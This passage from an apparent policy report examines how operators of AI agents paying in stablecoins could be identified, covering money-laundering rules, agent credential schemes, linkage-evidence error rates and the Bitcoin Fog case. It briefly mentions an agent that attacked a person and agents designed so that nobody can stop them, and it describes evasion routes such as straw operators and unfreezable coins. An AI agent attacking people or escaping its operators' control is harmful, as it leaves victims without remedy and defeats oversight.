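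Some investigators also choose not to expose an operator. *How a MEV bot hunts without a mempool*, an analysis of a trading bot on another network, Arbitrum, uses public data to connect eight contracts to one operator. It omits links to the addresses and transactions to avoid drawing attention to that operator.

### The searches nobody hears about

Cases like these cannot show how often tracing fails. The public usually hears about a search when a company discloses an incident, prosecutors bring charges or an operator comes forward. Searches that find nobody rarely make the news, and a company that names the wrong customer to the police may never learn of the mistake.

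Suppose investigators look for the operators of 1,000 agents and find 100. If the press reports half of the successes and 1% of the failures, readers will hear of 50 successes and 9 failures, and the success rate will seem to be 85% instead of 10%. To estimate the true rate, researchers would need to know how many requests companies received, how many led to an account, and how many of those accounts belonged to the right operator.

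## What know-your-agent schemes and money-laundering rules ask about the operator

Money-laundering law requires exchanges to check their customers' identities, so an exchange can usually name the customer behind a withdrawal. Whether such a duty covers an agent's wallet depends on who controls the key and which companies handle the payment. In know-your-agent schemes, the agent instead carries a signed statement about the party behind it, which it shows to anyone who asks.

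Some of these measures are laws, which bind everyone they cover. Others are technical standards or commercial terms, which apply only to those who adopt them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets anti-money-laundering standards that governments write into their own laws, and also publishes non-binding guidance.

| Measure | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FATF Recommendation 15 | International standard | Has covered virtual assets since 2018, through national laws |
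| FATF reports on wallets and decentralised finance | Official guidance | Published March and July 2026, not binding |
| EU Regulation 2023/1113, on information sent with transfers | Binding law | In force, with official guidelines applying since 30 December 2024 |
| EU Regulation 2024/1624, on money laundering | Binding law | In force, main duties apply from 10 July 2027 |
| US GENIUS Act, on stablecoins | Binding law | Enacted July 2025 |
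| US money-laundering rule for stablecoin issuers | Proposed rule | Proposed 8 April 2026, comments due by 9 June |
| US customer identification rule for stablecoin issuers | Proposed rule | Proposed June 2026 |
| KYA-OS, for agent identity | Technical standard | In development |
| Circle's and Coinbase's wallet limits | Commercial terms | In use |

### Duties that fall on intermediaries

Recommendation 15 applies to virtual asset service providers, which are people or firms that, as a business, exchange, transfer or keep virtual assets for others, or provide financial services for an issuer's sale of them. Providers must be licensed or registered, check their customers and report suspicious transactions. Under the Travel Rule, they must also send information about the payer and the payee with a transfer.

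Recommendation 15 does not require an operator to register if their agent buys data with the operator's own money, because the operator is not acting for anyone else. An operator whose agent trades with customers' money could well be a provider. The agent cannot be one, because the definition covers only natural and legal persons. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) likewise says that financial software is not a provider, even when the people who control it are.

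In a self-hosted wallet, which FATF calls unhosted, only the user controls the keys. According to FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), FATF's standards do not explicitly cover payments between two such wallets, because the standards generally place duties on intermediaries, not individuals. Sanctions are one exception, so an operator may still be legally barred from paying a listed person.

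Under FATF guidance, an exchange should collect information about both sides when a customer sends money to a self-hosted wallet. Some governments go further. Singapore expects its providers to take extra precautions, such as allowing only first-party transfers, in which the customer also owns the other wallet. Under that restriction, an operator could fund an agent's wallet from a personal exchange account after proving ownership of the wallet, but a stranger could not pay the agent from theirs. Germany licensed one issuer of euro tokens on the condition that it verify a wallet owner's identity before redeeming tokens to a self-hosted wallet. Either check would connect a name to the wallet but would not show who writes the agent's instructions.

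In a survey for its July update, FATF (2026) found that 58 of 66 governments rated direct wallet-to-wallet payments as high risk. Only 31 of 133 said they collect and assess figures on these payments, so at least 27 of the 58 presumably gave that rating without such figures.

The same update describes AI agents as tools criminals might use to find flaws in smart contracts and plan attacks. It also warns that criminals can run open models on their own hardware to avoid the safeguards of commercial AI platforms. Its discussion of self-hosted wallets does not mention agents, and neither do the corresponding passages of the March report.

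### In Europe, identification is one option among several

A 2024 package of EU laws brought exchanges and wallet companies, which the EU calls crypto-asset service providers, fully under money-laundering rules, including tighter controls on transfers that involve self-hosted wallets (Transparency International EU, 2026). The main regulation is already in force, but most of it applies only from 10 July 2027, according to CryptoSlate's *EU AML Package*.

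Article 40 of that regulation deals with self-hosted wallets. The European Union's *Measures to mitigate risks in relation to transactions with a self-hosted address* (2024) requires a provider to assess the risk of such transfers and then take one or more of these measures, in proportion to the risk:

- identify the payer or payee, or that party's beneficial owner, and verify the identity;
- ask for more information about where the crypto-assets came from and where they are going;
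- monitor the transactions more closely;
- take any other measure that reduces the risk of money laundering, terrorist financing or sanctions evasion.

Because one measure can be enough, a provider that judges the risk to be modest could monitor an agent's wallet without learning who operates it. Ledger Insights quotes a slightly stricter explanatory passage, under which providers are expected to establish the other party's identity "to the extent possible" but do not have to take on the wallet's owner as a customer.

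Article 40 does not mention AI agents or other software, and its definitions fit them poorly. A beneficial owner is a natural person who ultimately owns or controls a legal entity, a trust or a similar legal arrangement. If a company runs an agent and the provider treats the company as the payer, this definition identifies the people who own the company. If the provider treats the agent as the payer, the definition identifies no one, because an agent is not a legal entity or a trust.

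The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority could settle this. By 10 July 2027 it must issue guidelines on how to identify the parties behind self-hosted wallets and how to check whether a customer owns or controls one. The guidelines on identification must take account of the latest technological developments, so they could cover agents. But the main duties begin on the same day as the deadline, so providers may have little time to adapt.

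An older law, Regulation 2023/1113, governs the information that accompanies a transfer. It counts a transaction as a transfer only if at least one provider carries it out for the payer or the payee, so it excludes payments made directly between two self-hosted wallets (European Union, 2023). Ledger Insights' *EU Banking Authority crypto AML rules penalize self hosted wallets, DeFi* reports that official guidelines treat a provider's transfers to self-hosted wallets as high risk. However, the threshold for additional checks is €1,000, according to index.vn. An operator who tops up an agent's wallet with 50 USDC is far below that, and the agent's purchases may cost only a few cents each.

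### In the United States, the issuer's direct customers

Agents that pay through x402 usually use stablecoins, whose issuers can block particular addresses. US lawmakers have accordingly concentrated on issuers.

The GENIUS Act of July 2025 set up a federal framework for payment stablecoin issuers. FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, proposed a detailed rule on 8 April 2026 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) would treat issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US money-laundering statute. Issuers would also need the technical ability to block, freeze and reject transactions, according to Greenberg Traurig. The duties would start 12 months after the final rule is published, according to Mondaq. The agencies were taking comments until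 9 June, so the duties would start in June 2027 at the earliest.

KPMG (2026) point out that the duty to report suspicious activity would not extend to the secondary market, where holders pass tokens among themselves after the issuer has sold them and where agents make their payments. Sidley's *FinCEN, Office of Foreign Assets Control Propose Anti-Money-Laundering Program and Sanctions Requirements* notes that the April proposal leaves customer identification to a separate rule.

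The agencies proposed that rule in June. *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that issuers would have to identify only the customers they deal with directly. The agencies considered a "global" duty to check everyone who holds the coin, but provisionally rejected it as unfeasible.

Suppose an exchange buys USDC from the issuer, an operator buys 1,000 USDC from the exchange, and the operator sends it to an agent's self-hosted wallet. The issuer has identified the exchange and the exchange has identified the operator, but nobody has a customer relationship with the agent's wallet. The issuer could freeze that wallet if the police asked, but under the June proposal it would have no duty to find out who operates the wallet.

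FinCEN has also withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to require identifying information for smaller cross-border payments and to apply the requirement to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

### How an agent proves that somebody authorised it

If the law does not require anyone to identify the operator, the operator can still volunteer the information in a form that others can check. Most designs use decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, which *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) explains. An issuer signs a claim about somebody, a holder keeps the signed claim, and a verifier checks it. The holder creates a decentralised identifier from a public key and proves control of it by signing with the matching private key. A registry, often on a blockchain, stores the identifiers and a record of credentials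 that are no longer valid.

For an agent that buys price data, the process could work like this:

1. An identity-checking firm examines a company's documents and signs a credential stating that a certain identifier belongs to the company.
2. The company signs a delegation stating that the agent's identifier may spend up to 20 USDC a day on price data until the end of the month.
3. The agent shows both credentials to a seller, and signs a random number that the seller has just chosen to prove that it has its own key and is not replaying an old message.
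4. The seller checks the signatures, the date and the spending limit, and looks in the registry to see whether anyone has revoked either credential.

Each signature proves only that someone used a particular key, so the company's name is only as reliable as the firm that checked the company's documents.

A company that revokes an agent's delegation can also stop careful sellers from dealing with the agent, but the agent can still spend whatever is in its wallet. The key that signs the agent's credentials can differ from the key that signs its payments, and even when they are the same, a blockchain does not check the credential registry before it accepts a payment. To prevent the spending, the company has to move the money, change the limits in a smart account or cut off the agent's access to the payment key.

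### Four designs compared

KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, began at Vouched, a company that sells identity checks for people and agents. In March 2026, Vouched gave the specification, then called MCP-I, to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry standards body. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* describes three levels of conformance. Level 1 accepts existing login tokens. Level 2 adds decentralised identifiers, signed delegations and revocation. Level 3 adds a permanent audit record and management of the agent's identity over its lifetime.

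In early demonstrations of agents making purchases for consumers, the merchant could verify which agent was acting, who the human buyer was and what the buyer had permitted. But the buyer may not be the operator. If a shopping company runs the agent for thousands of customers, a credential that identifies one customer may not identify the company that controls the prompts and tools. The foundation reports interest in the voluntary standard from organisations in China and Korea, but this is not government policy.

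Ramil and colleagues propose a more ambitious research design, the ABCD Framework. Its four layers are an algorithmic fingerprint of the model, a behavioural fingerprint that the agent must keep matching, a cryptographic identifier, and a time-limited delegation from a human principal. The fingerprints are meant to catch an operator who registers one model and later swaps in another. But legitimate operators also change models. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh switched between several, and each switch would presumably need a new registration under this design.

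The delegation layer has a more serious weakness for anyone trying to find the operator, because its cryptography can prove that the agent acted for the holder of a certain key without revealing that person's name. This can happen because Ramil and colleagues let humans keep using their existing identifiers, such as an ordinary web login or a simple decentralised identifier.

A personhood credential certifies that a real human, rather than an AI, is behind an online account (summarised in Suzuki, 2026, *Internalising the Identity Primitive*). An operator might attach one to an agent to show that a person is behind it. If the issuer gives each person only one credential, a website could use them to limit how many agents each person runs. But the website would not learn who the person is, and an operator could pay a stranger to lend a credential.

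FATF suggests that a smart contract could require proof that a user has passed identity checks before it carries out a high-risk transaction. It also describes a French working group whose February 2025 report explored doing this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let users show that they have passed a check without revealing personal details.

| Design | What somebody signs | Who vouches for the operator | What the counterparty learns | How a credential ends | If the agent has none |
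|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KYA-OS | A delegation with a stated scope | An issuer that the counterparty trusts | The agent, the human buyer and the permissions | Revocation from Level 2 | The counterparty decides |
| ABCD Framework | A delegation for a limited time | Whoever issued the principal's existing identifier | The agent, its model and the principal's identifier | Expiry or revocation in a registry | The platform decides |
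| Personhood credential | A claim that a human is behind the account | The credential's issuer | That a human exists, but not who | The issuer withdraws it | The website decides |
| Identity check in a contract | A claim that the user passed the check | The firm that made the check | That the user passed | The contract consults an updated list | The contract refuses the transaction |

Only the check inside a contract automatically stops an agent that presents no credentials. With the other designs, the counterparty must either refuse the sale or accept an unknown customer. A bank may refuse, but a seller of price data has little reason to, because the payment is tiny and final and the seller doesn't have to trust the buyer once the money has arrived. Registration under ERC-8004 is also optional.

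### Naming a company, a collective or nobody

Both a credential and a legal rule must name a party, and the simplest party to name is a company. A company can sign contracts, obtain a licence and pay compensation, so a rule can name it along with someone there who can stop the agent. Naming the employee who wrote the prompt instead would work poorly, because that employee may have no authority over the agent and no means to compensate anyone.

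Several companies may share control of an agent when one supplies its software, another sets its objective and a third keeps the wallet key. For a similar problem in decentralised finance (DeFi), the financial services that run on smart contracts, FATF looks at who can make the main decisions, whatever their title. Signs of control include the power to change or pause the code, set fees and limits, manage the funds, or run the website that customers use. The equivalents for an agent would be control of its prompt, tools, spending limits, server and earnings. FATF adds that having several controllers does not reduce anyone's obligations.

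FATF's test applies to services that handle money for others, so it does not currently cover most agents. It would still be a sensible starting point for an agent rule, because whoever can change or stop an agent can prevent further harm.

The test is also useful for collectives, where those with formal power over an agent may not be those who control it in practice. Token holders can vote on what an agent does, but they may delegate their votes to a few active members. FATF advises supervisors to check whether tokens are concentrated in a few wallets, and whether one person holds tokens through several wallets that seem unrelated. It does not treat people as controllers merely because they share in widely distributed profits, so someone who owns a small stake in an agent and never influences it would not be responsible for it under this test.

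Founders have used such structures to avoid regulation. The company bZeroX transferred control of its trading software to Ooki DAO, a group of token holders who voted on changes. The company's founders promoted the move as a way to avoid US commodities law. They kept tokens and still influenced decisions. In June 2023, a federal judge held that the DAO was a "person" under that law and ordered it to pay more than $643,000. The case is a weak precedent because the DAO never appeared in court to argue its side.

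The hardest case is an agent whose private key no person is meant to hold, for example because it is sealed in a trusted execution environment. FATF's definition of an unhosted wallet is hard to apply here because it assumes a user with exclusive control over the keys. The EU's definition does not have this problem, because it covers any ledger address not linked to a service provider, whether or not a person holds the key.

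Someone can control an agent even if nobody holds its private key. Suzuki built an agent whose neural-network weights are derived from its private key by a fixed calculation. A public blockchain checks this link every time the agent updates its state and rejects any impostor with different weights. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a Solana test network. The design gives strong evidence that the same program is still running, but Suzuki acknowledges that an operator who hosts it could halt or seize it. That operator would be the obvious party to name.

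If nobody can stop or change an agent, FATF's approach identifies no one as its operator. FATF calls a financial service that nobody can control in this way truly decentralised and places it outside its standards. An older experiment suggests how an agent might reach this condition. Suzuki reports that Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami demonstrated an Ethereum contract that copied itself and paid for the copies by selling digital artworks.

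A rule could still make whoever launched the agent responsible for it. This would remove the incentive to give up control just to escape responsibility. The launch is also the last chance to buy insurance, deposit money for possible victims or build in an off switch. But a person who has truly lost control cannot carry out continuing duties, such as freezing funds or reporting suspicious payments. The rule might also punish programmers who publish code that others then use. FATF's test is meant to avoid this by separating individual contributors from people with real control. A one-time duty at launch would avoid the first problem, and limiting it to the person who funds and starts the agent would reduce the second.

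FATF distinguishes services with identifiable controllers, services that nobody controls, and services that somebody controls but whose controllers the authorities cannot identify. The standards apply to this third category in principle. If the authorities have tried every reasonable way to identify the controller and failed, they may in practice treat the service like one that nobody controls, though FATF expects them to keep looking. An operator who stays hidden can therefore avoid the standards' duties in practice.

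Few governments have experience with this. In FATF's survey, 132 of 142 said they had not identified any DeFi service in their territory that qualifies as a provider. Four had imposed licensing or registration requirements on such services, and two had licensed or registered one.

### Payments that no checkpoint sees

Money-laundering checks and agent credentials work only where an agent deals with a regulated company or a participating seller, and an agent can do business elsewhere. Suppose an operator withdraws 200 USDC from an exchange to an agent's self-hosted wallet. The agent pays another agent for data, and that agent spends the money on computing power. The exchange knows who made the withdrawal, but no company has a duty to identify either party to the later payments. If the first agent instead earns its money by selling services to other agents, there is no withdrawal to link it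 to its operator.

FATF wants governments to monitor whether people increasingly buy goods and services with stablecoins without converting them through an exchange, but says data on such purchases are still limited.

Regulators could narrow the gap by putting duties on the facilitators that relay agents' payments, since a few of them handle nearly all x402 traffic. It is unclear whether FATF's standards already cover facilitators, which relay payments but do not hold the payer's money. The standards exclude businesses that provide only ancillary products, such as hardware wallets, but include those that actively facilitate transfers for others. Even if the standards apply, the facilitator's customer may be the seller, in which case a customer check would not identify the agent's operator. An agent could also avoid facilitators by sending an ordinary transfer.

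Stablecoin issuers could do more, because their control extends to payments between self-hosted wallets. FATF recommends that governments consider requiring issuers to use allow-lists, which would let only approved addresses hold or transfer a token. If approval required an identity check, an agent without a known operator could not use that token. Hong Kong's monetary authority has looked at such technologies, including digital identities and the ERC-3643 token standard. But an allow-list would also shut out everyone else who has not been checked, and it would be much closer to the "global" duty that the US agencies considered unfeasible.

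It would also affect only the tokens that use it. FATF reports that freezes of the stablecoin USDT may push sanctioned Iranian organisations towards other stablecoins such as DAI, which has no freeze function. After an issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial group, the group launched its own dollar-pegged coin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. An operator who wants to avoid identification could have an agent use such a coin, but the agent could then buy only from sellers who accept it.

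## What linkage evidence can do under such rules

Payments between self-hosted wallets can bypass every company that has to check its customers, but they still appear on the ledger, so someone could try to use linkage to identify the operator of the agent behind a payment. How accurate linkage must be depends on the consequences of a match. A registry that asks an operator for one more document can accept many more mistakes than a court that sends somebody to prison.

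### Checking a declared operator

Suppose a registry lists 100,000 agents, and 1% of the entries name a false operator. An automatic test compares each agent's behaviour with that of its named operator and flags the entry if they don't match. It flags 80% of the false entries, but also 2% of the accurate ones.

| | False entries | Honest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 800 | 1,980 |
| No alert | 200 | 97,020 |
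| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 |

Only 800 of the 2,780 alerts (29%) are correct, because honest entries are much more common. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half the alerts to be correct, and to about 0.09% for 90% to be correct.

A false-alarm rate of 2% is tolerable if the registry responds to an alert only by writing to the named person or company to ask whether the agent is theirs. If a stranger had used their name, they would say no. At half an hour per alert, these checks would take 1,390 hours, or about 1.7 hours for each false entry found. The same rate would be unacceptable if every alert froze a wallet, because 1,980 honest operators would lose access to their money.

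A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the alerts, would leave 640 true alerts and about 40 false ones, so 94% would be correct. But this works only if the two tests' errors are independent. If an operator hired a contractor to write the agent's prompt, tests of writing style and working hours might both be wrong for the same reason.

The evidence on agents falls far short of 80% detection with 2% false alarms. Luo and colleagues found that agents' posts on Moltbook were only slightly more similar to their owners' tweets than to those of random owners. If both sets of similarity scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that caught 80% of false entries would also flag about 64% of honest ones. A threshold that flagged only 2% of honest entries would catch about 6% of false ones, or roughly 60 of the 1,000. Operators who choose a false name that resembles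 their own profile would be even harder to catch.

A payment can be better evidence than resemblance. If a company's publicly known wallet funded the agent, that supports the company's claim to operate it. The lack of such a payment is only weak evidence against the claim, because many honest operators fund their agents through an exchange.

### Grounds for asking a company for its records

Linkage can also give investigators a reason to ask an exchange or a model provider for a customer's details. The law sets no fixed error rate for the match behind such a request. US courts decline to attach a percentage to probable cause, the standard for a search warrant, and a subpoena usually requires less. A wrong match exposes an innocent customer's records to investigators, although those records may also clear the customer. If one match in four were correct, investigators would examine three innocent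 customers for every operator they found. That might be acceptable if they requested only an account holder's name, but much less so if they requested months of private conversations with a language model.

A funding trail that ends at an exchange can often meet this standard. If the sending address belongs to the exchange, the transfer to the agent's wallet is certain. The customer who ordered it may not be the operator, but the request can help to determine that. Searching a provider's logs for a planted code likewise starts from the agent's own activity and doesn't require a suspect.

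A text match is much weaker evidence of identity when few targets have a true match. Lermen and colleagues tested a web-search agent on Hacker News targets who all had a public profile to find, and it named 67% of them correctly and 7.4% wrongly. Suppose it also gave a wrong name for 7.4% of people who had no such profile. If one target in ten had a profile, 10,000 searches would produce about 670 correct names and 740 wrong ones. If one in a hundred had a profile, there would be about 67 correct names and still about 740 wrong ones, so only about 8% of the names would be correct.

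These figures come from human accounts full of biographical detail, and many agents' accounts contain less of it. A name found this way might justify reading more public material, but it is poor grounds for opening that person's accounts.

### What the judge accepted in the Bitcoin Fog case

In *United States v. Sterlingov*, a federal court in Washington had to decide whether a jury could hear evidence from blockchain tracing when nobody knew its error rate. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixing service for bitcoin. Their experts used Reactor, a program made by the tracing company Chainalysis, to attribute more than 900,000 addresses to the service. Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) describes the three methods that Reactor combines:

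- **Co-spending.** A bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses at once. The sender needs the private key of each, so one party probably controls them all.
- **Behaviour.** Some services leave patterns on the blockchain that set them apart from others.
- **Outside information.** Leaks, court documents and exchanges can connect an address to a named service.

The defence called Reactor "junk science" and argued that it had no known error rate and had not been peer reviewed. The defence's expert, Jonelle Still of the rival company CipherTrace, wrote that the attributions were "unverifiable" and that no standards body oversees tracing companies, according to Fortune (2024).

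In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), issued on 29 February, Judge Randolph Moss partly agreed, noting that not all of Reactor's methods had undergone peer review and that Chainalysis did not collect its errors in one place. He admitted the evidence anyway because he found it "more likely than not" that the testimony rested on reliable methods. That standard applies to what a jury may hear. At trial, the prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence could still challenge the software.

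Moss relied on several checks from outside the software. An FBI analyst testified that subpoenaed exchange records consistently confirmed Reactor's attributions. The analyst also traced undercover payments through Bitcoin Fog manually and confirmed that they ended up in the right cluster. A competitor's program gave similar, though not identical, results. Sterlingov's pretrial testimony matched the links Reactor had drawn between Bitcoin Fog and his accounts. Money Laundering News reports that a confidential cooperating defendant in another matter or investigation reviewed a set of clustered addresses and found 99.9146% of them correct.

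At that rate, about 770 of the 900,000 addresses would be wrong. But the figure comes from one person's review, and it measures whether addresses belong to a cluster, not whether a particular person controls it.

The decision fits current guidance on expert evidence. A 2023 note to the federal rule, quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test*, advises that judges should "where possible" receive an estimate of a method's error rate. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire has read the note to mean that a known error rate is preferable but may not always be available.

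A jury convicted Sterlingov on 12 March 2024, and a court sentenced him that November to 12 years and 6 months in prison (Willkie, 2024). He argued on appeal that prosecutors had not tied any crime to Washington and had relied on circumstantial forensic evidence (Keely, 2025, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*). The appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026, finding the forensic evidence linking him to Bitcoin Fog sufficiently reliable (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

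The ruling gives only limited support to linkage for agents. Co-spending, the most widely accepted of Reactor's methods, depends on bitcoin payments that draw on several addresses. An ordinary Ethereum transaction has one sender, so investigators must rely on weaker signs such as common funding. Exchanges could also confirm which addresses were theirs, but no company can do this for a group of private wallets whose operator is unknown. US appeals courts have accepted software that interprets DNA samples, but *AI Takes the Stand* explains that they did so where its output could be tested. The studies of agent wallets had no known operators to test their clusters against.

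### Proving who is responsible

A civil claim normally succeeds if the evidence as a whole makes it more than 50% likely to be true. Criminal courts require a much higher probability but don't specify a number. According to an old legal maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this would require a probability of guilt above 10/11, or about 91%. An alert from the screening example has only a 29% chance of being correct, so by itself it would fail even the civil standard.

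Prosecutors in the Bitcoin Fog case did not rely on tracing alone either, but also used forum posts, internet addresses and material found in Sterlingov's possession. Such evidence is necessary because tracing a wallet can identify the right household or company without showing who acted. At a September 2026 trial over the theft of about $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance, the defence argued that prosecutors could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*.

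An agent may have acted when no one was at a keyboard. A court would need to know what the operator instructed, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether an outsider had hijacked it. Linkage evidence can support a case built on prompts, logs and account records, but it cannot establish those facts, even if it identifies the operator correctly.

### Unregistered agents and innocent people

The main argument for linkage is that it can work on agents whose operators never register or register falsely. Investigators can also re-examine old payments when an exchange releases a record or an operator makes a mistake. Grouping 200 wallets can help an issuer or a seller respond to them as one fleet, even if the operator's name is unknown.

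But the same methods work on people who have done nothing wrong. Lermen and colleagues argue that pseudonymous users were safe largely because identifying them took hours of skilled work, and that language models remove the need for much of it. A person may have good reasons to keep an agent's purchases separate from their name, such as an illness or an abusive former partner. Regulators may need to search only for dangerous agents, but once a method is public, stalkers and fraudsters can use it too.

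Someone who wants to shift the blame can also plant traces. An agent's posts can mention another person's employer, and its registry entry can list another company's website. Anyone can send tokens to an address without its holder's agreement, so a payment from an agent's wallet to a person's wallet proves little. A payment in the other direction is better evidence, because it normally requires that person's key. Error rates measured on people who weren't trying to mislead anyone may be far too low when someone has planted traces.

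Linkage also favours companies with large private collections of data. Moss observed that people could check some of Reactor's clusters with "a pad of paper, a pencil, and hours of work". That is true of co-spending, which uses public records, but less so of attributions based on leaks or on identifiers a company has collected over years. Chainalysis resisted requests for Reactor's source code, according to Accounting Today's *Wall Street-backed crypto tracer under attack ahead of trial*, although Moss found that the defence had received extensive information about how the program works. An ordinary operator accused by a registry would probably have neither the data nor the money to challenge a match.

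### Limits in data-protection law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, information is personal data if it relates to a person whom somebody can identify, directly or indirectly. Recital 26 includes pseudonymous data that further information could connect to a person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used", judged by factors such as their cost and the available technology. A wallet address can therefore be personal data before anyone has identified its user, and more addresses may qualify as searches become cheaper.

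A company that links wallets to people needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6. A private firm would probably cite its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the interests of the people it is searching for. Several other duties bear directly on linkage:

- Article 5 requires reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. A false match is inaccurate data about an innocent person.
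- Article 14 requires the company to inform people whose data it obtained elsewhere, normally within a month. There are exceptions, for example where this would seriously impair the purpose of the work.
- Article 22 restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a machine makes alone. This could prevent a registry from freezing wallets automatically after an alert.

The GDPR protects human operators but not companies as such, and a separate directive governs police investigations. British law goes further. Section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified them, with defences for preventing crime and for acting in the public interest. The offence fits a redacted customer file, like the one from Celsius, better than the public ledger,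 which no organisation has de-identified.

### Dividing the operator's identity between two agencies

A rule could instead record every operator's identity in advance but hide it from the public. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system designed to do this through a method they call split-knowledge binding. Its builders planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026. The paper predates the launch and contains no measurements from real use. Some of the researchers work for the institutions that built the system, and they acknowledge that this limits their independence.

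An operator first proves their identity, partly through a facial check, to a service run by China's Ministry of Public Security. The service sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the country's economic planning agency. The SIC always receives the same number for that person, while other organisations receive different ones. The operator then registers each agent's public key with the SIC, which issues a credential stating that the agent's operator is a verified person.

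| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| MPS | The reference number and the person's identity | Any record of the agent |
| SIC | The reference number and the agent's key and identifier | The person's identity |
| Seller or website | Proof that the agent has a verified operator | The reference number and the identity |

When a service requires accountability, the agent presents a fresh proof with each call, and the service keeps it. To trace an agent, a legal authority must first compel the SIC to disclose the reference number, and then compel the MPS to say whose number it is. Only that authority sees both records, so a thief who copied one agency's database would learn names or agents, but not which name belongs to which agent.

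The division is institutional, not cryptographic. Each agency is supposed to act only on a valid legal instrument, but no technical control stops it from answering an improper demand. Both agencies belong to the same state, which can compel them. Each keeps its own log, and no oversight body can currently combine the logs to review a complete trace. The system also does not notify the operator. He and colleagues concede that a cryptographic scheme requiring several parties to contribute to each trace would resist abuse better. They argue that this kind of escrow is defensible only where courts credibly constrain the tracing authority, but decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

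Binding an agent is voluntary under current Chinese law, so an operator can leave a harmful agent out of the system. The pressure to join depends on how many services require the credential.

### Straw operators and injured parties

A straw operator is a real person who registers an agent that someone else controls. The controller might pay or coerce that person, or trick them into completing the identity check. Every step of the trace then works correctly, but the trace leads to the wrong person. He and colleagues expect a market in verified identities to develop, as it has under other real-name rules. Their system lets a controller use one straw for many agents, because a person who passes the check once can bind any number of them.

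The SIC can see how many agents share a reference number, so one person with thousands of agents might attract attention. Spreading the agents among many straw operators would make that sign much weaker. Linkage could help if, for instance, agents with 50 different registered operators all received their money from one wallet and returned their profits to it. As with any funding cluster, the common source might be a legitimate wallet company, so the pattern would justify asking for records but not punishing the wallet's owner.

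An injured party, such as a defrauded customer, has no private way to identify an agent's operator and must persuade the authorities to start a trace. The victim can supply signed messages from the agent or point to services that kept its proofs. A stablecoin transfer need not include these proofs, so a victim who has only the payer's address may be unable to show which registered agent was involved. If the trace leads to a straw operator with no money, the victim may get no compensation. Victims in other countries face a further obstacle because no agreements yet exist for recognising agent identities across borders.

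He and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that if victims could run a search, so could the platforms and criminals that the system is meant to protect operators from. The authorities can at least have an agent's credentials revoked without revealing who operates it. Services that check credentials would then refuse the agent's next call, though it could still deal with services that don't.

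### Open registers, divided records and inference

| | Open registration | Split-knowledge binding | Inference after the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns the operator's name | Anyone who can read the register | An authority that compels both agencies | Whoever makes the search |
| Which agents it covers | Those that register | Those whose operators bind them | Any that leave enough traces |
| What it produces | A declared name, perhaps verified | A verified person | A probable match or none |
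| Main way it fails | False or missing entries | Straw operators | Wrong names and planted traces |
| What an injured party can do | Contact or sue the named operator | Ask the authorities to trace | Search, or pay a tracing company |
| Main risk of abuse | Platforms and strangers | The state | Anyone with enough data |

Open registration is the most useful option for an injured party if the entry is true, and it suits companies whose details are already public. It exposes an individual who runs one agent at home more, because any seller or stranger could learn that person's name. Split-knowledge binding removes this exposure but requires the operator to trust the state. It also identifies a definite person rather than a probable one, which He and colleagues consider essential for a legal remedy, although that person may be standing in for the real operator.

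Operators can still be identified by inference under either form of registration. In the Chinese system, each agent has a public identifier that stays the same across services, so companies could pool their records and build a profile of its behaviour. He and colleagues accept that an agent booking one household's appointments may reveal that household, whatever the identity system hides. Dividing the official record between two agencies therefore protects an operator only as long as the agent's activity doesn't reveal who the operator is.
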